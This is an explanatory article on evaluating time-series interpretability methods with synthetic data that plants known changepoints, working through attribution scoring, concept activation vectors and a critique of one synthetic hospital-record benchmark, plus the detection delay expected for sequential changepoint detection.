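# Testing interpretability methods on synthetic time series with known changepoints

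## What a test with planted patterns consists of

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as a patient's heart rate taken every hour or a pump's vibration taken every second. Each moment in the sequence is called a step, and when several quantities are measured in parallel, each is called a channel. Neural networks can learn to classify time series or forecast from them, but nobody can tell why a network gave a particular answer just by reading its parameters. Interpretability methods are meant to explain these answers. Most of the methods used on time series return a score for each channel at each step, which is meant to be high where that input strongly influenced the prediction.

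Such scores can be wrong, and the errors are hard to detect with real data. Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, ran four methods on a single diabetes prediction by one network and got four conflicting explanations. One method counted the patient's body mass index as evidence for diabetes, another as evidence against it. The patient's record can't show which is right, because the explanations are about how the network made its prediction. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, attributes the difficulty of evaluating explanations to the lack of independent knowledge of which inputs matter to a model. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, report that no empirical check they could think of separated faults in the explanation method from faults in the model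 and side effects of altering the data. For example, an explanation that highlights an absurd input may be correct if a faulty model relies on that input.

In a photograph of a dog, a person can see whether the highlighted region covers the dog. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (Ismail, Gunady and colleagues, 2020) points out that people can't check explanations by eye this way when the data are many channels of numbers. Rawal and colleagues note that, of roughly 300 papers proposing new explanation methods, one in three offered only anecdotal evidence that the method worked.

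Researchers usually avoid the problem by making the data themselves. They plant a pattern at a known place in artificial time series and train a model on them. They can then compare the explanation with the planted pattern.

### The five parts

A planted test needs:

1. a generator, which is a program that produces labelled series and plants a pattern in chosen series, from a chosen step;
2. a trained model, usually a neural network that has learned to predict the label from the series;
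3. an explanation method, which takes the model and a series and returns scores;
4. a ground-truth mask, which is a table of zeros and ones in the shape of the series, with ones at the steps and channels that a correct explanation should highlight;
5. a score for how well the explanation agrees with the mask.

Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, used a very simple generator. Each series has 150 steps and is a sum, x = n + f, where n is random noise with mean zero and variance one, and f is the planted pattern, which is zero except in one window of 30 or 60 steps. Inside the window, f is a constant in some datasets and a bump, a sine wave or a rising line in others. The window falls at a random place in each series so that a network can't learn the class from position alone, and the window's location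 serves as the mask. They then trained two standard network designs to separate two classes, with above 90% accuracy in nearly every case, and used three explanation methods to score the steps of 300 test series.

*xaitimesynth* (Baer, 2026), which describes a software package for building such tests, states the assumption that makes the model's accuracy important: if the planted pattern is the only difference between the classes, a model with high accuracy is probably using it. The assumption fails when the generator leaves a shortcut, an unintended difference between the classes. Shortcuts are easy to create by accident. Suppose a designer raises a window of steps in one class only and then rescales every series to mean zero, as is routine before training. The rescaling pushes all the other steps in that class below zero, so a model can tell the classes apart from steps that the mask marks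 as uninformative.

### Changepoints

A changepoint is a step at which the process that generates the series changes. Truong, Oudre and Vayatis (2018), in *Selective review of offline change point detection methods*, put it in terms of stationarity: the statistical character of the series stays the same within each stretch and changes abruptly between stretches. The simplest case is a level shift. Write yₜ for the value at step t, τ for the changepoint, μ for the mean before it, Δ for the size of the shift and εₜ for noise with mean zero. Apart from the choice of letters, the definition in Grantham, Clarke and Shi (2026), in *Changepoint Detection As Model Selection*, is then:

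yₜ = μ + εₜ for t < τ

yₜ = μ + Δ + εₜ for t ≥ τ

A new gauge at a weather station can cause a shift of this kind. In a variance shift the mean may carry on as before while the size of the fluctuations changes:

yₜ = μₜ + εₜ, where εₜ has variance σ₁² for t < τ and variance σ₂² for t ≥ τ

Grantham and colleagues, for example, describe a pig's liver kept functioning outside the body with an artificial fluid. Its surface temperature fluctuated a lot for about ten hours, then much less once the organ was no longer fit for transplant.

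After a large level shift, almost any single value reveals the change. A variance shift shows in the spread of several values together, so a single value usually carries little information about it, and it is less obvious which of those time steps an explanation should mark as important.

In a planted test, the designer chooses the changepoint τ or has the program draw it at random, whereas statisticians who detect changepoints have to estimate τ from the data. The designer then checks whether an explanation of a model trained on the planted data correctly identifies τ.

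### Presence, onset and use

A researcher may want to know whether a pattern or hidden condition is present in a series, at which step it started, or whether the model uses it for its prediction. An explanation can be right about one of these and wrong about the others. *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) computes presence at every step, which gives a curve that also shows the onset, and uses a different formula for influence on the prediction. The paper warns that a condition can be present without the model using it. For example, a network might detect that an infection has begun and still base its forecast of kidney injury on something else.

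### Explanation methods in brief

An attribution method scores each input value by its importance to a prediction. Sundararajan and colleagues define the score aᵢ as the contribution of input xᵢ to the model's output F(x), relative to the output for a neutral baseline input x′, such as a series of zeros.

The gradient takes the least computation of these methods. It measures how fast the output changes in response to a small change in each input. It works poorly where the output has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function of one variable, x, that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the method assigns x no importance, even though x is the only input and increasing it from 0 raised the output from 0 to 1.

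Integrated gradients, their remedy, adds up gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual input:

aᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, this gives x a score of 1. In general, the scores sum to F(x) − F(x′), so the method distributes the whole change in output among the inputs.

Occlusion replaces an input, or a block of neighbouring time steps, with a baseline value and records how much the output changes. Shapley-based methods, which come from the theory of cost sharing, switch the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time, record how much each switch changes the output, and average these changes over many orders of switching.

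These methods can disagree even when they are applied correctly. For example, a model might output the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an actual input of (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input because it is the smaller one and so determines the output. The Shapley calculation gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is somewhat subjective. The model is completely transparent, so the disagreement is about what "contribution" means, and adding planted data won't resolve it.

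Researchers use concept methods to look for signs of a whole condition, such as "infection", in a network's internal activations, whereas attribution methods give each laboratory value a separate score. The researcher collects examples with and without the condition and, most often, trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations. The direction the classifier finds between the groups is called a concept activation vector.

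### Two kinds of ground truth

The mask records where the designer put the informative signal, which is ground truth about the data. It may not match the inputs the trained model uses, which are the ground truth about the model. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) stress in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* that a faithful explanation should reflect how the model works, even where the model relies on a spurious correlation.

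A model may not use a planted pattern at all. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2021) discusses planting a new feature, such as a watermark, that is perfectly correlated with the label. If the original features already predict the label well, a model may reach high accuracy without using the watermark. An explanation that gives the watermark no credit is then correct, but scoring it against a mask drawn around the watermark would count it as wrong. The paper proposes reassigning labels until the original features no longer predict them, so that the model has to rely on the watermark to predict well.

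The more common problem is probably that a model uses only part of the pattern, which it can do and still be accurate. If a level shift always occurs at the same step and is twice as large as the standard deviation of the noise, the average of any four shifted values is enough to separate shifted from unshifted series about 98% of the time. If the mask marks sixty steps, a model can reach that accuracy using only four of them, and a faithful explanation of it will seem to miss most of the pattern. Ismail and colleagues note that the positions of the informative inputs in their own data are known, but the model might not need all of them. Rawal and colleagues object in principle to fixing one correct answer for each series, because the correct explanation may change when the model does.

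Perturbation tests probe ground truth about the model more directly, and they need no mask. The tester alters the inputs that an explanation marks as important and measures how far the model's output changes. Baer and colleagues use a version called the degradation score. The tester replaces time steps one by one with zeros or noise, starting from the highest attribution score in one run and the lowest in the other, and records the model's confidence after each replacement. The score is the average gap in confidence between the two runs. It lies between −1 and 1, and it is positive if removing the supposedly important steps lowered confidence more.

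Ismail and colleagues warn that an altered series may be unlike anything in the model's training data, which alone can make the model's output degrade sharply. With synthetic data, they can reduce the problem by drawing replacement values from the process that generated the background, which nobody can do exactly for a hospital record. They also object that tests which remove a fixed number of inputs use only the ranking of the inputs. Attribution scores often drop steeply, so neighbouring inputs in the ranking can have very different scores.

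### A ten-step series worked by hand

Suppose a series with one channel and ten steps has a level shift at step 7 that lasts to the end, and an attribution method returns the scores below. A designer could mark only the onset, step 7, or every step from 7 to 10.

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution score | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
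| Mask: onset only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask: from onset | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Comparing scores with a mask of zeros and ones requires a threshold. A threshold of 0.25 selects steps 7, 8 and 6. Precision is the fraction of selected steps that the mask marks, and recall is the fraction of marked steps that the threshold selects. Under the onset-only mask, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1/1. Under the mask that marks the steps from the onset on, precision is 2/3 and recall is 2/4.

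Any single threshold is arbitrary, so researchers run through all of them. Plotting precision against recall gives the precision-recall curve, and the area under it is the AUPRC. A common way to compute it by hand is to go down the ranking (here 7, 8, 6, 3, 5, 9, 1, 10, 2, 4), note the precision each time a marked step turns up, and average. With only the onset marked, the one marked step comes first and the AUPRC is 1. With steps 7 to 10 marked, the marked steps come in places 1, 2, 6 and 8. The precisions there are 1/1, 2/2, 3/6 and 4/8, and their average is 0.75. (Baer and colleagues join the points of the curve with straight lines, which can give slightly different figures.)

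The AUROC is the area under a different curve, which plots recall against the fraction of unmarked steps that the threshold wrongly selects. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen marked step scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one. Under the wider mask, the marked step scores higher in 17 of the 24 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.71.

| | Onset only | From onset |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps marked | 0.10 | 0.40 |
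| AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Normalised AUPRC | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| AUROC | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| Share of total attribution on marked steps | 0.39 | 0.65 |

So the same explanation can get a perfect or a middling score depending on the mask, and researchers disagree about which mask is right. Baer and colleagues may have run into this problem when they got low scores for level shifts. They suspect that the methods were picking out the changepoints while the mask covered the whole window. By contrast, an explanation that ranked steps 9, 10, 8 and 7 highest, in that order, would have an AUPRC of 1 under the wider mask and 0.25 under the narrow one. The choice of mask can therefore determine which of two methods scores higher. However, the original scores do better under the wider mask on the measure in the table's last row, which Baer's package calls relevance mass accuracy. This is partly because a wider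 mask includes more of any attribution, good or bad.

That last effect is why chance levels matter. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, explain that a random ranking has an AUROC of 0.5 whatever the mask, while its AUPRC equals the share of marked inputs. An AUPRC of 0.4 is thus worthless if the mask covers 40% of the steps and respectable if it covers 2%. To compare across masks, Baer and colleagues use the normalised form

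(AUPRC − share) / (1 − share)

which is 0 at chance level, 1 for a perfect ranking and negative for anything worse than chance. For the wider mask it comes to (0.75 − 0.40)/0.60, or 0.58.

The rule that a random ranking scores the share of marked steps is only approximate on very short series. Manzhos, Ianevych and Melnyk (2025), in *Average Precision at Cutoff k under Random Rankings*, derive the exact expected value for a random ranking when the area is computed by averaging precisions, as above. For ten steps it is 0.29 with one step marked and 0.53 with four. With 0.53 as the baseline, the explanation's 0.75 normalises to 0.47, which is lower than the rule gave. The difference hardly matters with 60 of 150 steps marked, as in some of Baer and colleagues' datasets, where the exact value is 0.42 and the share is 0.40.

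## A hidden concept that switches on at a random step

Mincu and colleagues wanted to test explanations of networks that forecast from hospital records, so they needed data in which they fully controlled a hidden condition, which they call a concept. In their synthetic dataset, the concept is either absent from a series or starts at a random step. From that step on, it changes some of the channels and switches on the label that the network has to predict. This makes the dataset one of the clearest synthetic tests of whether an interpretability method can detect that a concept is present, when it starts and whether the network uses it.

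### Generating one series

Each series has 100 steps and ten channels, which start out as Gaussian noise with mean zero. There are two concepts, C₁ and C₂, and two labels, y₁ and y₂. For each concept, the generator:

1. draws an onset step at random, with every step from 1 to 100 equally likely;
2. decides with probability 0.5 whether the concept is present at all;
3. if it is present, sets the concept's label to 1 from the onset to the end, with a probability that the designer chooses;
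4. decides for each channel whether the concept shows up there, again with a probability that the designer chooses;
5. adds a pattern to the selected channels from the onset to the end.

In the main experiment, C₁ acts on five channels and C₂ on the other five. The pattern is a sinusoid of fixed frequency and amplitude, added to the noise. The generator draws a separate onset for each concept, so C₁ might start at step 20 and C₂ at step 71 of the same series. It draws an onset even when the concept is absent, so series without the concept can later be aligned by onset with the others.

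The label also has a value at every step, and the network has to predict it from the steps so far. Mincu and colleagues set the label's probability to 1, so y₁ is 1 at exactly the steps where C₁ is on, and the same holds for y₂ and C₂.

The paper reports accuracy over all steps, and a program that always output "absent" would be right about 75% of the time. Only half the series contain the concept. In those series, an onset at step t means the label is on for 101 − t steps, which averages 50.5 out of 100, so about 25% of all steps are positive.

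The code also supports harder designs. The two concepts can share channels and jointly set one label, for example through AND (both must be on) or OR (either is enough). Some channels can be binary, with values that are coin flips until the onset and equal 1 with probability 0.95 afterwards. A joint label changes the base rate a lot. Under AND, both concepts are present in a quarter of the series, and in those the label turns on at the later of two random onsets, so it is on for the last third of the series on average. About 8% of steps are therefore positive, and always answering "absent" is right 92% of the time. Under OR, about 42% of steps are positive, and the same answer is right only 58% of the time.

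### The printed algorithm gives different data

Mincu and colleagues also print the generator as pseudocode, and it departs from their description in three places.

The pseudocode draws a variable for whether each concept is present but never uses it. Run as written, it would put both concepts in every series and make half of all steps positive. It also redraws the noise in all ten channels for each concept, so adding C₂ would erase C₁. The actual data can't have either problem, because the paper plots separate curves for series with and without each concept, and the network responds to both concepts. These are probably mistakes in writing up the code.

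The remaining discrepancy is harder to dismiss. According to the text, the generator adds a sinusoid to the noise. The pseudocode instead takes the sine of the noise that is already there:

xₜ ← εₜ + sin(xₜ), where εₜ is fresh noise and xₜ is the old noise

The sine of a random number is also random, so the planted change affects only the variance. The mean stays at zero, and there is no periodic signal. If the 0.5 in the pseudocode is the variance of the noise, sin(xₜ) has variance (1 − e⁻¹)/2, or about 0.32, and the total variance rises from 0.50 to 0.82 at the onset.

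The network's accuracy doesn't show which version it was trained on, because a network could do well on either. Ten steps of five channels give fifty values, enough to tell the two variances apart roughly nine times in ten. The text is probably the better guide, since it describes the sinusoid's frequency and amplitude explicitly, but only the code that Mincu and colleagues released can confirm this. Anyone who rebuilds the dataset from the printed algorithm will be running a different test from the one the text describes.

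### Building a concept activation vector over time

The explanation method extends Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), which Been Kim and colleagues introduced for image classifiers in 2018. In the standard example, a researcher wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. The researcher trains a linear classifier to separate one layer's activations for images with stripes from its activations for images without them. The concept activation vector (CAV) is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the activations for striped images.

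A time series has activations at every step, so the researcher also has to choose which steps to use. The network here has three stacked layers of LSTM units, a recurrent design that carries a summary of earlier steps forward. Each layer has 64 units, so its activation at step t is a vector aₜ of 64 numbers. Mincu and colleagues take the window from the onset to 25 steps later and compare three ways of using it:

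- The end-point strategy uses only the activation at the end of the window, on the assumption that the last step sums up what came before.
- The window strategy uses the activation at every step of the window as a separate example.
- The difference strategy subtracts the activation at the onset from the one at the end, so the classifier learns from the change.

Each CAV uses 100 examples from the validation set, drawn only from series on which the network is right at 80% of steps or more. When the concept starts early enough for the whole window to fit in the series, a network that missed it entirely would be right at no more than 74% of steps, and the filter would remove the series. So the CAV comes from series where the network has already largely recognised the concept.

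To decide whether a layer encodes a concept, Mincu and colleagues resample the examples 100 times and measure the linear classifier on time steps left out of training. They also shuffle the concept labels 1,000 times and retrain, which shows how well a classifier does by luck. A CAV counts as significant if its balanced accuracy and its AUROC both beat the shuffled versions at p < 0.05. (Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy on positive and negative examples, so guessing scores 50% whatever the base rate.)

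This is quite a weak test. Passing it shows that the activations carry some information about the concept, but not whether the network's output depends on that information.

### A score for presence and a score for influence

The presence score measures how closely an activation lines up with the CAV. With v as the CAV scaled to length one:

presence at step t = (aₜ · v) / ‖aₜ‖

This is the cosine of the angle between them, and it runs from −1 to 1. In their experiments, however, Mincu and colleagues use a lagged version that replaces aₜ with the change over the previous 25 steps:

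lagged presence at step t = ((aₜ − aₜ₋₂₅) · v) / ‖aₜ − aₜ₋₂₅‖

They chose it with concepts in mind that develop over time, such as an illness that gets worse.

The two formulas can behave very differently on a concept that switches on once and stays on. Suppose a layer has two units, the CAV is (1, 0), and the activation is (−1, 1) before the onset and (1, 1) after it. The plain score goes from −0.71 to 0.71 and stays there. The lagged score compares (1, 1) with (−1, 1) for the first 25 steps after the onset, which gives a change of (2, 0) and a score of 1. After that, both activations are (1, 1), so the change is zero. In a real network some noise would remain, and because the formula divides by the length of the change, a tiny random fluctuation could produce a score as large as the onset did. So the lagged score can mark a transition well but be of very little use for determining whether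 the concept is on 40 steps later. Mincu and colleagues acknowledge that the score saturates when presence doesn't vary within the lag.

The influence score, called conceptual sensitivity, asks how much the output would change if the activation moved slightly in the direction of the CAV. With h as the part of the network from that layer to the output:

sensitivity at step t = ∇h(aₜ) · v

The original TCAV method computes the fraction of a class's examples that have positive sensitivity, while Mincu and colleagues average the sensitivities.

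### Results

They generated 10,000 series. On 1,000 test series, the network reached 95.34% accuracy, an AUROC of 0.927 and an AUPRC of 0.851. The accuracy is good but less striking than it looks, because always answering "absent" would score 75%. The network removes about four fifths of the errors that baseline would make. The AUPRC is 0.80 when normalised so that chance is 0.

The next table gives the linear classifiers' accuracy in per cent. The number before each slash is for held-out time steps, and the number after it is for all steps of 500 other series. An asterisk marks a CAV that was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

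| Concept and layer | Window | End point | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| C₁, layer 0 | 89.0 / 87.7 | 93.5 / 85.1 | 71.4 / 81.1 |
| C₁, layer 1 | 89.1 / 89.4 | 94.3 / 90.3 | 73.0* / 83.0 |
| C₁, layer 2 | 91.6 / 90.5 | 95.5 / 92.5 | 76.4 / 83.2 |
| C₂, layer 0 | 91.8 / 86.7 | 85.3 / 83.4 | 70.0 / 76.4 |
| C₂, layer 1 | 91.2 / 89.2 | 89.9 / 91.0 | 72.3* / 84.4 |
| C₂, layer 2 | 92.9 / 90.7 | 92.2 / 91.2 | 74.2* / 82.4 |

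The numbers after the slashes are the better test. The held-out steps may come from the same series as the training steps, and a recurrent network's activations at neighbouring steps are very similar because they depend on mostly the same inputs.

Two of the paper's summaries are more favourable than these figures. The main text reports that all three strategies give significant CAVs for both concepts, but three of the six difference CAVs are not significant after correction. The discussion concludes that the window strategy consistently generalises better across time steps, but on the synthetic data the window and end-point strategies both average 89% on new series, and the end-point strategy is ahead in four of the six rows. The window strategy's score drops slightly less from held-out steps to new series, and the conclusion may be based mostly on the hospital data.

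Oddly, the difference strategy does 6 to 12 points better on new series than on held-out steps. One possible explanation is that the new-series figure is plain accuracy, although the paper describes the measures as balanced. In that case the baseline would be 75% instead of 50%, and a result of 76.4% would be close to worthless.

For the lagged presence score, Mincu and colleagues shifted all the series so that the onset fell at step 50, then averaged the curves. In series where the concept was present, the average was negative before step 50 and jumped above zero at that step. The sensitivity curves also came out as planned, with only C₂ having sensitivities clearly different from zero for y₂, and only C₁ for y₁.

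### When the concept and the label coincide

A correct method should produce these results, but the experiment's design makes it easy for a wrong method to produce them too. They therefore give the method only limited support.

Since y₁ equals C₁ at every step, a network that predicts y₁ has to encode C₁, at least near its output. In the last layer this is close to a mathematical necessity, because the output is a fully connected layer that computes w·aₜ + b and squashes the result to a probability p. The weights w and bias b thus already define a linear classifier for C₁, which is right at about 95% of steps. If another linear classifier beats chance in this layer, that is evidence only that the network can predict y₁.

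The sensitivity score in the last layer has a similar problem. It equals p(1 − p)(w·v), which is positive whenever the CAV points within 90 degrees of the output weights. We should expect this, because both directions come from fitting the same split of on-steps and off-steps. Finding a concept in the first two layers is a bit more informative, because a network could compute the answer only in the last layer.

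I think this means that the positive results can't distinguish "the network represents C₁" from "the network represents its own answer". 

The near-zero results are stronger evidence, because a method that did not distinguish information encoded in the activations from information used for the prediction would have failed here. Linear classifiers find C₁ in the activations with about 90% accuracy, yet moving the activations along its direction hardly affects y₂.

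The generator's options allow a harder test. With an AND label, C₁ is on at 25% of steps but the label is on at only 8%, so the correct output is 0 at about two thirds of the steps where C₁ is on. A CAV that only copied the output would miss those steps. A designer could also leave C₁ in the channels and train the network on y₂ alone. If the C₁ classifier then did well while the sensitivity stayed at zero, that would be a clear example of a concept that the network encodes but doesn't use.

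### What the curves say about timing

The jump at step 50 is weaker evidence than it appears that the method finds the onset, partly because Mincu and colleagues used the known onsets to build the CAVs. The test isn't fully circular, since they then applied the CAVs to other series without supplying the onset. But someone with real records usually has no list of onsets for building CAVs.

Averaging also hides the errors in individual series. If the score crossed zero at step 45 in half the series and at step 55 in the other half, the average would cross at about step 50, although every crossing was five steps off. A sharp jump in the average limits how widely the crossings can be scattered, but a claim about timing needs the error in steps for each series. It also needs an allowance for detection delay, the time any method takes to gather enough evidence.

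The negative lagged scores before the onset mean that the activations have been moving away from the concept's direction over the last 25 steps. Mincu and colleagues read these scores as the concept being absent, but if the network had settled into an "absent" state, the score should stay near zero.

Mincu and colleagues take the gradient after the squashing function, so every sensitivity contains the factor p(1 − p). This factor is 0.25 when the prediction is uncertain (p = 0.5) and 0.01 when it is confident (p = 0.99). Sensitivity will therefore tend to be highest while the prediction is changing, even if the concept's effect before squashing is the same at every step. They attribute low sensitivity before the onset to the concept's absence, which is hard to reconcile with their earlier remark that sensitivity can't reveal presence. Saturation is the simpler explanation, and they describe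 it in their discussion section. They suggest using both scores mainly at the moment an alert goes off, which seems right.

### How much the vector depends on the examples

All of these scores depend on a CAV estimated from a limited set of examples, and theoretical work since 2025 has examined how stable that estimate is.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, held the concept examples fixed and varied the randomly chosen reference examples. They trained 50 CAVs at each sample size between 10 and 300, and repeated this ten times, on models for images, tables, text, and images combined with text. The variance of the CAV fell roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of reference examples, and they proved the same rate for logistic regression under mild conditions. The variance of a single input's sensitivity falls at the same rate, but the variance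 of the standard TCAV score often stopped falling as N grew.

The reason is that the TCAV score counts how many inputs have a positive sensitivity. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple model. Suppose the estimated sensitivity for one input is normally distributed around its true value μ with variance σ²/N, where N is the number of examples. The chance of a positive sign is then Φ(√N μ/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If μ is a tenth of σ, going from 100 to 400 examples raises the chance from 84% to 98%. If μ is zero, the chance is 50% for any N.

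In the synthetic data, C₁ should have no effect on y₂. Counting how many sensitivities were positive might have produced a TCAV score of 0.3 in one run and 0.8 in another. Mincu and colleagues avoided this by averaging the sensitivities, and their curves correctly stay near zero.

The two 2026 papers recommend different ways to compute a TCAV score. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend splitting the reference examples into several modest sets, training a CAV on each and averaging the scores, which reduces the variance in proportion to the number of runs. *α-TCAV* recommends using all the examples to train one CAV and replacing each 0-or-1 value in the score with Φ(S/τ), where S is the sensitivity and τ its estimated standard error. A sensitivity of half a standard error then counts as 0.69 instead of 1. With a different scaling, the method matches the average multi-run score with about a third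 less variance. That result assumes normally distributed CAVs and a known covariance, so repeated runs are probably still safer where the covariance is hard to estimate.

More examples won't remove a bias in how the researcher chose them. In *Concept Activation Vectors*, Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) note that one common type of CAV is the average activation of the concept examples minus that of the non-concept examples. Its expected value is μ₂ − μ₁, the difference between the two groups' true means, so changing the non-concept group changes the direction even with unlimited data. They also constructed an attack, presented as a worst case, that adjusts a CAV to push the sensitivities of chosen image classes towards a chosen sign, which shifts the TCAV scores too. Their paper includes a small experiment on time series made from a sinusoid, a linear trend and noise, but the concept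 (high frequency) holds for the whole series, with no changepoint.

The choice of controls could matter a lot in a changepoint test. Mincu and colleagues take theirs from series without the concept. Using the steps before the onset in the same series would require less data. But those steps always come before the concept steps, and a recurrent network's activations can drift over time, so the resulting CAV could partly encode elapsed time.

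Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found related problems in image models. A CAV can be entangled with another concept, so that a vector for "striped" also responds to "red". It can also depend on location, representing stripes on the right of an image rather than stripes in general. CAVs for the same concept in different layers can affect the output differently, so Nicolson and colleagues recommend building CAVs in several layers.

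Mincu and colleagues built CAVs in all three layers. They also drew C₁ and C₂ independently, which removes the most obvious source of entanglement. In a time series, the equivalent of location is the time since the onset. A CAV trained on the first 25 steps could in principle encode "has just switched on" rather than "is on". The window CAVs were still 87% to 91% accurate over all the steps of new series, so this can't be all they encode. But those figures combine steps soon after the onset with steps long after it, and a breakdown by time since onset would show whether accuracy declines.

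## How soon a change can be known, and how timing is scored

The designer of a planted test knows the exact onset, but the model receives only noisy values. Suppose the noise in a channel has a standard deviation of 1 and the mean rises from 0 to 1 at step 50. About 31% of the values after the onset are closer to the old mean than to the new one. A model that processes the series step by step therefore needs several steps to distinguish the change from noise, and an explanation that tracks when the model detects the change should show that delay.

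### Adding up the evidence

Statisticians study this problem as sequential changepoint detection. A detector reads one value at a time and raises an alarm once the evidence for a change is strong enough. Xie, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection*, start from the simplest case, in which the values are independent, with a known probability density f₀ before the change and f₁ after it. The evidence in a value x is then its log-likelihood ratio:

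ℓ(x) = ln(f₁(x) / f₀(x))

The log-likelihood ratio ℓ is negative on average before the change and positive on average after it. Its average after the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence D, which measures how much information each step gives about the change. For a level shift of size Δ in noise with variance one, ℓ(x) = Δx − Δ²/2 and D = Δ²/2, so halving the shift cuts the information per step to a quarter.

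The best-known detector is CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It keeps a running total

Wₜ = max(0, Wₜ₋₁ + ℓ(xₜ))

and raises an alarm when W reaches a threshold b. For a shift of 1, the values 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.8 contribute −0.3, 0.9, 0.4 and 1.3, and the total goes 0, 0.9, 1.3, 2.6. Without the floor at zero, a long quiet stretch would build up a large negative total, and the detector would have to work it off before it could respond to a change.

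Lowering the threshold shortens the delay in detecting a change but makes false alarms more likely. Xie and colleagues show this on one series with a shift of only 0.1 at step 500. CUSUM raised the alarm 60 steps late with a threshold of 2, and raised a false alarm at step 112 with a threshold of 1.

Two averages describe the trade-off. The average run length to a false alarm is the number of steps a detector goes on average before it raises an alarm in a series with no change. The average detection delay is the number of steps from the change to the alarm. Gary Lorden, who according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024) developed the first theory of the worst case, proved in 1971 that for long run lengths CUSUM's worst-case delay is about as short as any detector can achieve:

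delay ≈ ln(run length to a false alarm) / D

If the detector raises a false alarm once every 1,000 steps on average, the numerator is 6.9. A shift of 1 then takes about 14 steps to detect, and a shift of 0.5 takes about 55.

These figures are first-order approximations. The ratio of the true delay to the formula's value approaches 1 as the run length grows without limit, and 1,000 steps isn't very long. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives CUSUM's run length as eᵇ only up to a constant factor, so the threshold b that gives a run length of 1,000 can be well below ln 1,000. The last column of the next table uses statistician David Siegmund's finer approximation for a detector whose total is zero when the change comes.

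| Level shift, in standard deviations of the noise | Information per step (D) | Delay by the first-order formula | Delay by the finer approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 14 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 55 | 31 |
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 1,382 | 243 |

For the smallest shift, the first-order formula gives a delay longer than the average wait for a false alarm, which can't be right. The finer figure also suggests that the 60-step delay in Xie and colleagues' example was unusually short by chance, since their threshold of 2 corresponds to a run length of roughly 1,000. The first-order formula is still useful for comparing changes of different kinds, because the delay depends mainly on D.

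It also assumes that the detector knows both distributions. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) treats the case where the detector knows only the family each distribution belongs to. The information per step is then the divergence between the distribution after the change and whichever permitted "before" distribution is hardest to tell from it. This divergence is never larger than D, so the delay is the same or longer. A network trained on thousands of planted series can learn both distributions fairly well, but the formula probably underestimates the delay for kinds of change that were rare in the training data.

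### The delay in the ten-channel data

The formula applies to Mincu and colleagues' dataset, in which each concept changes five of the ten channels. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026), a review of detection with several channels, gives the same lower bound on the delay. If the noise is independent across channels, the total information is the sum of the information from the five changed channels.

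The two versions of the generator give quite different delays. If the concept adds a sinusoid of amplitude 1 to noise with variance 0.5, each channel contributes an average of 0.5 nats of information per step. The five channels together contribute 2.5 nats, so the delay at a run length of 1,000 is about 3 steps. Noise with variance 1 would increase the delay to 5 or 6 steps. The amplitude matters more because the information grows with its square. With the noise variance still at 0.5, a sinusoid of amplitude 0.5 would give a delay of about 11 steps.

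If the generator instead adds the sine of the old noise, as in the printed pseudocode, only the variance changes. For two normal distributions with the same mean, the divergence is

D = (r − 1 − ln r) / 2

where r is the variance after the change divided by the variance before. The pseudocode writes the noise as N(0, 0.5), which may mean a standard deviation of 0.5 or a variance of 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the variance rises from 0.25 to 0.45, the five channels together give 0.52 per step, and the delay is about 13 steps. With a variance of 0.5, the delay is about 19 steps. (Both figures treat the values after the change as normally distributed, which slightly overstates the delay.)

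The network's accuracy limits how late it can have reacted to a change. Mincu and colleagues' network was wrong at about 4.7% of steps, and half the series contain a given concept. Even if every error were a late reaction, the network would have missed only about 9 of the 100 steps, on average, in a series with the concept. A delay of that length is consistent with either version of the generator.

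The delay also affects the concept activation vectors built with the window strategy. If only the variance changes, a cautious detector would raise an alarm only about halfway through the 25-step window, so the network's activations before that point may look much like those in series without the concept. The end-point strategy avoids this problem.

### Why the planted onset can be the wrong target

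Suppose a model that sees only the past reads a series whose level shifts by 0.5 at step 40. Even a near-optimal detector would react at about step 71 on average. One explanation method produces a curve that jumps at step 40, and another produces a curve that jumps at step 71. Measured against the planted onset, the first curve has no timing error and the second is 31 steps late. But if the curve is meant to show when the model detected the change, and the model's output changed at step 71, only the second curve is faithful. The first method may have picked up the onset from the raw data or from the examples used to build it.

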